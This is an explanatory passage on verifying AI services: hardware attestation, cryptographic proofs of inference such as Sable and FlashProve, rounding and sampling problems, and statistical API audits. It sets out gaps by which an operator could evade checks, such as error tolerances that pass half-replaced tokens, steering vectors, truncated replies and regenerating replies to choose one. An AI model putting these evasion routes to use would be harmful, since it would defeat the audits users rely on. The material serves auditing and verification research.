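Apple's threat model for PCC includes sophisticated attackers with physical access. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, an outside observer monitors the checks. On Google Cloud, the list of approved hardware should make it harder to use a key stolen from a chip elsewhere. These measures protect users against thieves and dishonest suppliers, but would protect them less against an operator that ran the whole process itself.

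### Why a vote count is easier to check than a reply

Two other methods don't rely on special hardware. An operator can prove mathematically that a particular model produced a reply, or outsiders can test statistically whether a service is using the model it advertises. Both methods face a difficulty that elections don't.

Anyone can check that an election result follows from the listed votes by adding them up. A laptop can add the roughly ten million votes in Texas's Senate race in less than a second. Recomputing a refusal rate from a log is just as easy, but each entry in that log comes from a far longer calculation. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 260 trillion operations to process 4,096 tokens.

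A verifiable election hides how each person voted but publishes the method of counting. With a commercial AI model, outsiders can't see other users' requests, and they usually can't see the weights that turn a request into a reply either, so they couldn't repeat the calculation even if they had enough computers.

### Proofs that a model produced a reply

In a proof of inference, the operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, *W*. For each reply *y*, it then proves that *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *x* is the prompt, *r* is a random number used to generate the reply and *F* is the model's calculation. The person checking the proof doesn't need the weights.

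Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. If someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*, an auditor can pick a random list of numbers *v* and compare *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*. If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 75 million multiplications, instead of the 125 billion needed to recompute *C*. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables like these, and modern proof systems extend the same idea to the rest of the calculation.

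The proofs are still slow for the operator to produce, although proving times have fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an older system, zkLLM, to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports 92.5 seconds on one AI chip for a 4,096-token sequence from a model with more than four times as many parameters. That proof costs about 6.4 cents and still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

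Sable's proofs are at least 135 megabytes for the full model and gradually reveal its weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference that keeps a model's weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users currently can't tell whether a reply came from the advertised model or from one that a routing service substituted to save money. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

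| System | Model | Parameters | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |

The three tests used different equipment and proved different things, so their speeds aren't directly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the reply. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. Solberg also notes that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as complete. A classifier that stopped an answer halfway could therefore go unnoticed.

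Proving every reply would be far too expensive for a large service. At 6.4 cents per proof, proving a billion replies a day would cost $64 million a day. *IMMACULATE* proposes proving only a small random sample. Proving 10,000 replies would cost about $640 and give a 95% chance of catching an operator that used the wrong model for 0.03% of requests.

An auditor can use even less computation by checking only a small part of a single calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the server commits to all the intermediate numbers and then opens a random path through them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds. But each proof includes the weights along that path, so a company with a secret model would reveal a little of it every time.

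### What a proof would show about a refusal

If the model itself writes the refusal, a proof can show that the committed model produced it. If a separate classifier blocks the request, the model may never run, leaving no reply to prove. The first version of Song's design does not cover separate classifiers, although an operator could commit to each one and prove its decisions separately. The operator would also have to prove that the account rules and thresholds it used were the ones in its policy.

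Undisclosed degradation is harder to detect. Song includes hidden instructions in the commitment, so an operator couldn't secretly add a sentence telling the model to do poor work. But the design is mainly meant to catch operators that save money by skipping calculations, and it tolerates errors below a set limit. At the default limit of 50%, an operator could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. A steering vector added at one point in the model could also pass, because it would alter only a small part of the calculation.

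Tightening the limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of random samples Song's design checks per reply from 315 to 2,073. Sable has no such tolerance and would expose any change to the calculation, including the addition of a steering vector.

### Rounding errors and random choices

Exact proofs require a calculation that always gives the same result, but the calculations in AI models usually don't. Computers round the numbers they work with, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on the type of chip or how many other requests it is processing.

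The differences are tiny, but when two possible next words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and that can change the rest of the response. A borderline request might get "I can" on one server and "I can't" on another, even though both run the same model and neither has been tampered with.

Sable avoids this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The operator must then serve that version, because a proof about a different one wouldn't apply to the reply Ruth received. When the original and whole-number versions always chose the most likely next token, they disagreed at about one position in seven on a standard collection of text. But for the two newer models that Solberg tried, their scores on two general tests differed by no more than 1.7 percentage points. Song instead lets the operator run its normal model and allows for rounding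 at each step. In tests on five models, this raised no false alarms in 1.85 million checked blocks of the main calculations.

Models also choose words partly at random, so a dishonest operator could generate several replies and pick the one it wanted. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 20% of the time. If the operator generated three replies to Ruth's request, it would have at least one refusal to send her 49% of the time and at least one answer 99% of the time. In either case, it could prove that the committed model had produced the reply it sent.

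To prevent this, the random number must come from a source the operator can't control. Sable derives it partly from a number the user's software supplies. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice, and Song's design doesn't protect against an operator that keeps trying new values for its own share of the randomness.

### Statistical tests of an API

Outsiders can test a service without the operator's help by sending requests and judging whether the replies look like the advertised model's. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the substitutions they might find, including a smaller model from the same family or a model from another company. Such a test can wrongly flag a service that runs the advertised model, or miss a substitution.

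Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tested a method that runs the advertised model on the auditor's own computer. For each token in a reply, the model calculates how surprising that token is. A token with a probability of one half scores 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. If *s* is a token's actual surprise, *H* the average surprise the model would expect there and *σ*² the variance, the score for the whole reply is

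*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*².

A reply from the right model should usually score close to zero. But honest companies use different settings, such as a higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more varied. The method therefore finds the temperature that best fits all the replies, then counts those that still score above 3. With 200 replies, it flags a service if that count exceeds a threshold of five to eight, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

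Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. They also simulated services that answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the method caught at least 69% of these services in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Each test cost less than 16 cents in API charges and used two to eight minutes of time on an AI chip. Two older methods, adjusted to allow for the same range of honest settings, caught none of the main substitutes in short replies.

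The method had the most trouble detecting substitution by the advertised model's previous release. In one combination, it caught almost none of the substitutions even when the older model produced a quarter of the replies. Repeated testing would also produce false accusations, about three or four a year for a service tested weekly with a false-alarm rate of 6.9%. An auditor would therefore need to confirm each alarm with new requests.

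These methods require a copy of the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which introduced one of the older methods, also assumes that the auditor has a faithful copy. Outsiders can therefore test whether a company is serving the real version of a public model such as Qwen, but not whether Anthropic is serving the real Claude Fable 5.

Such tests would miss rare interventions even if Anthropic published the weights. If an operator weakened 0.03% of its replies, a sample of 200 ordinary requests would have only about a 6% chance of including an affected one, and a single odd reply wouldn't trigger an alarm. A service that openly added its own instructions to every request was much easier to detect. The method flagged it in 79% of tests with short replies and 99% with long ones.
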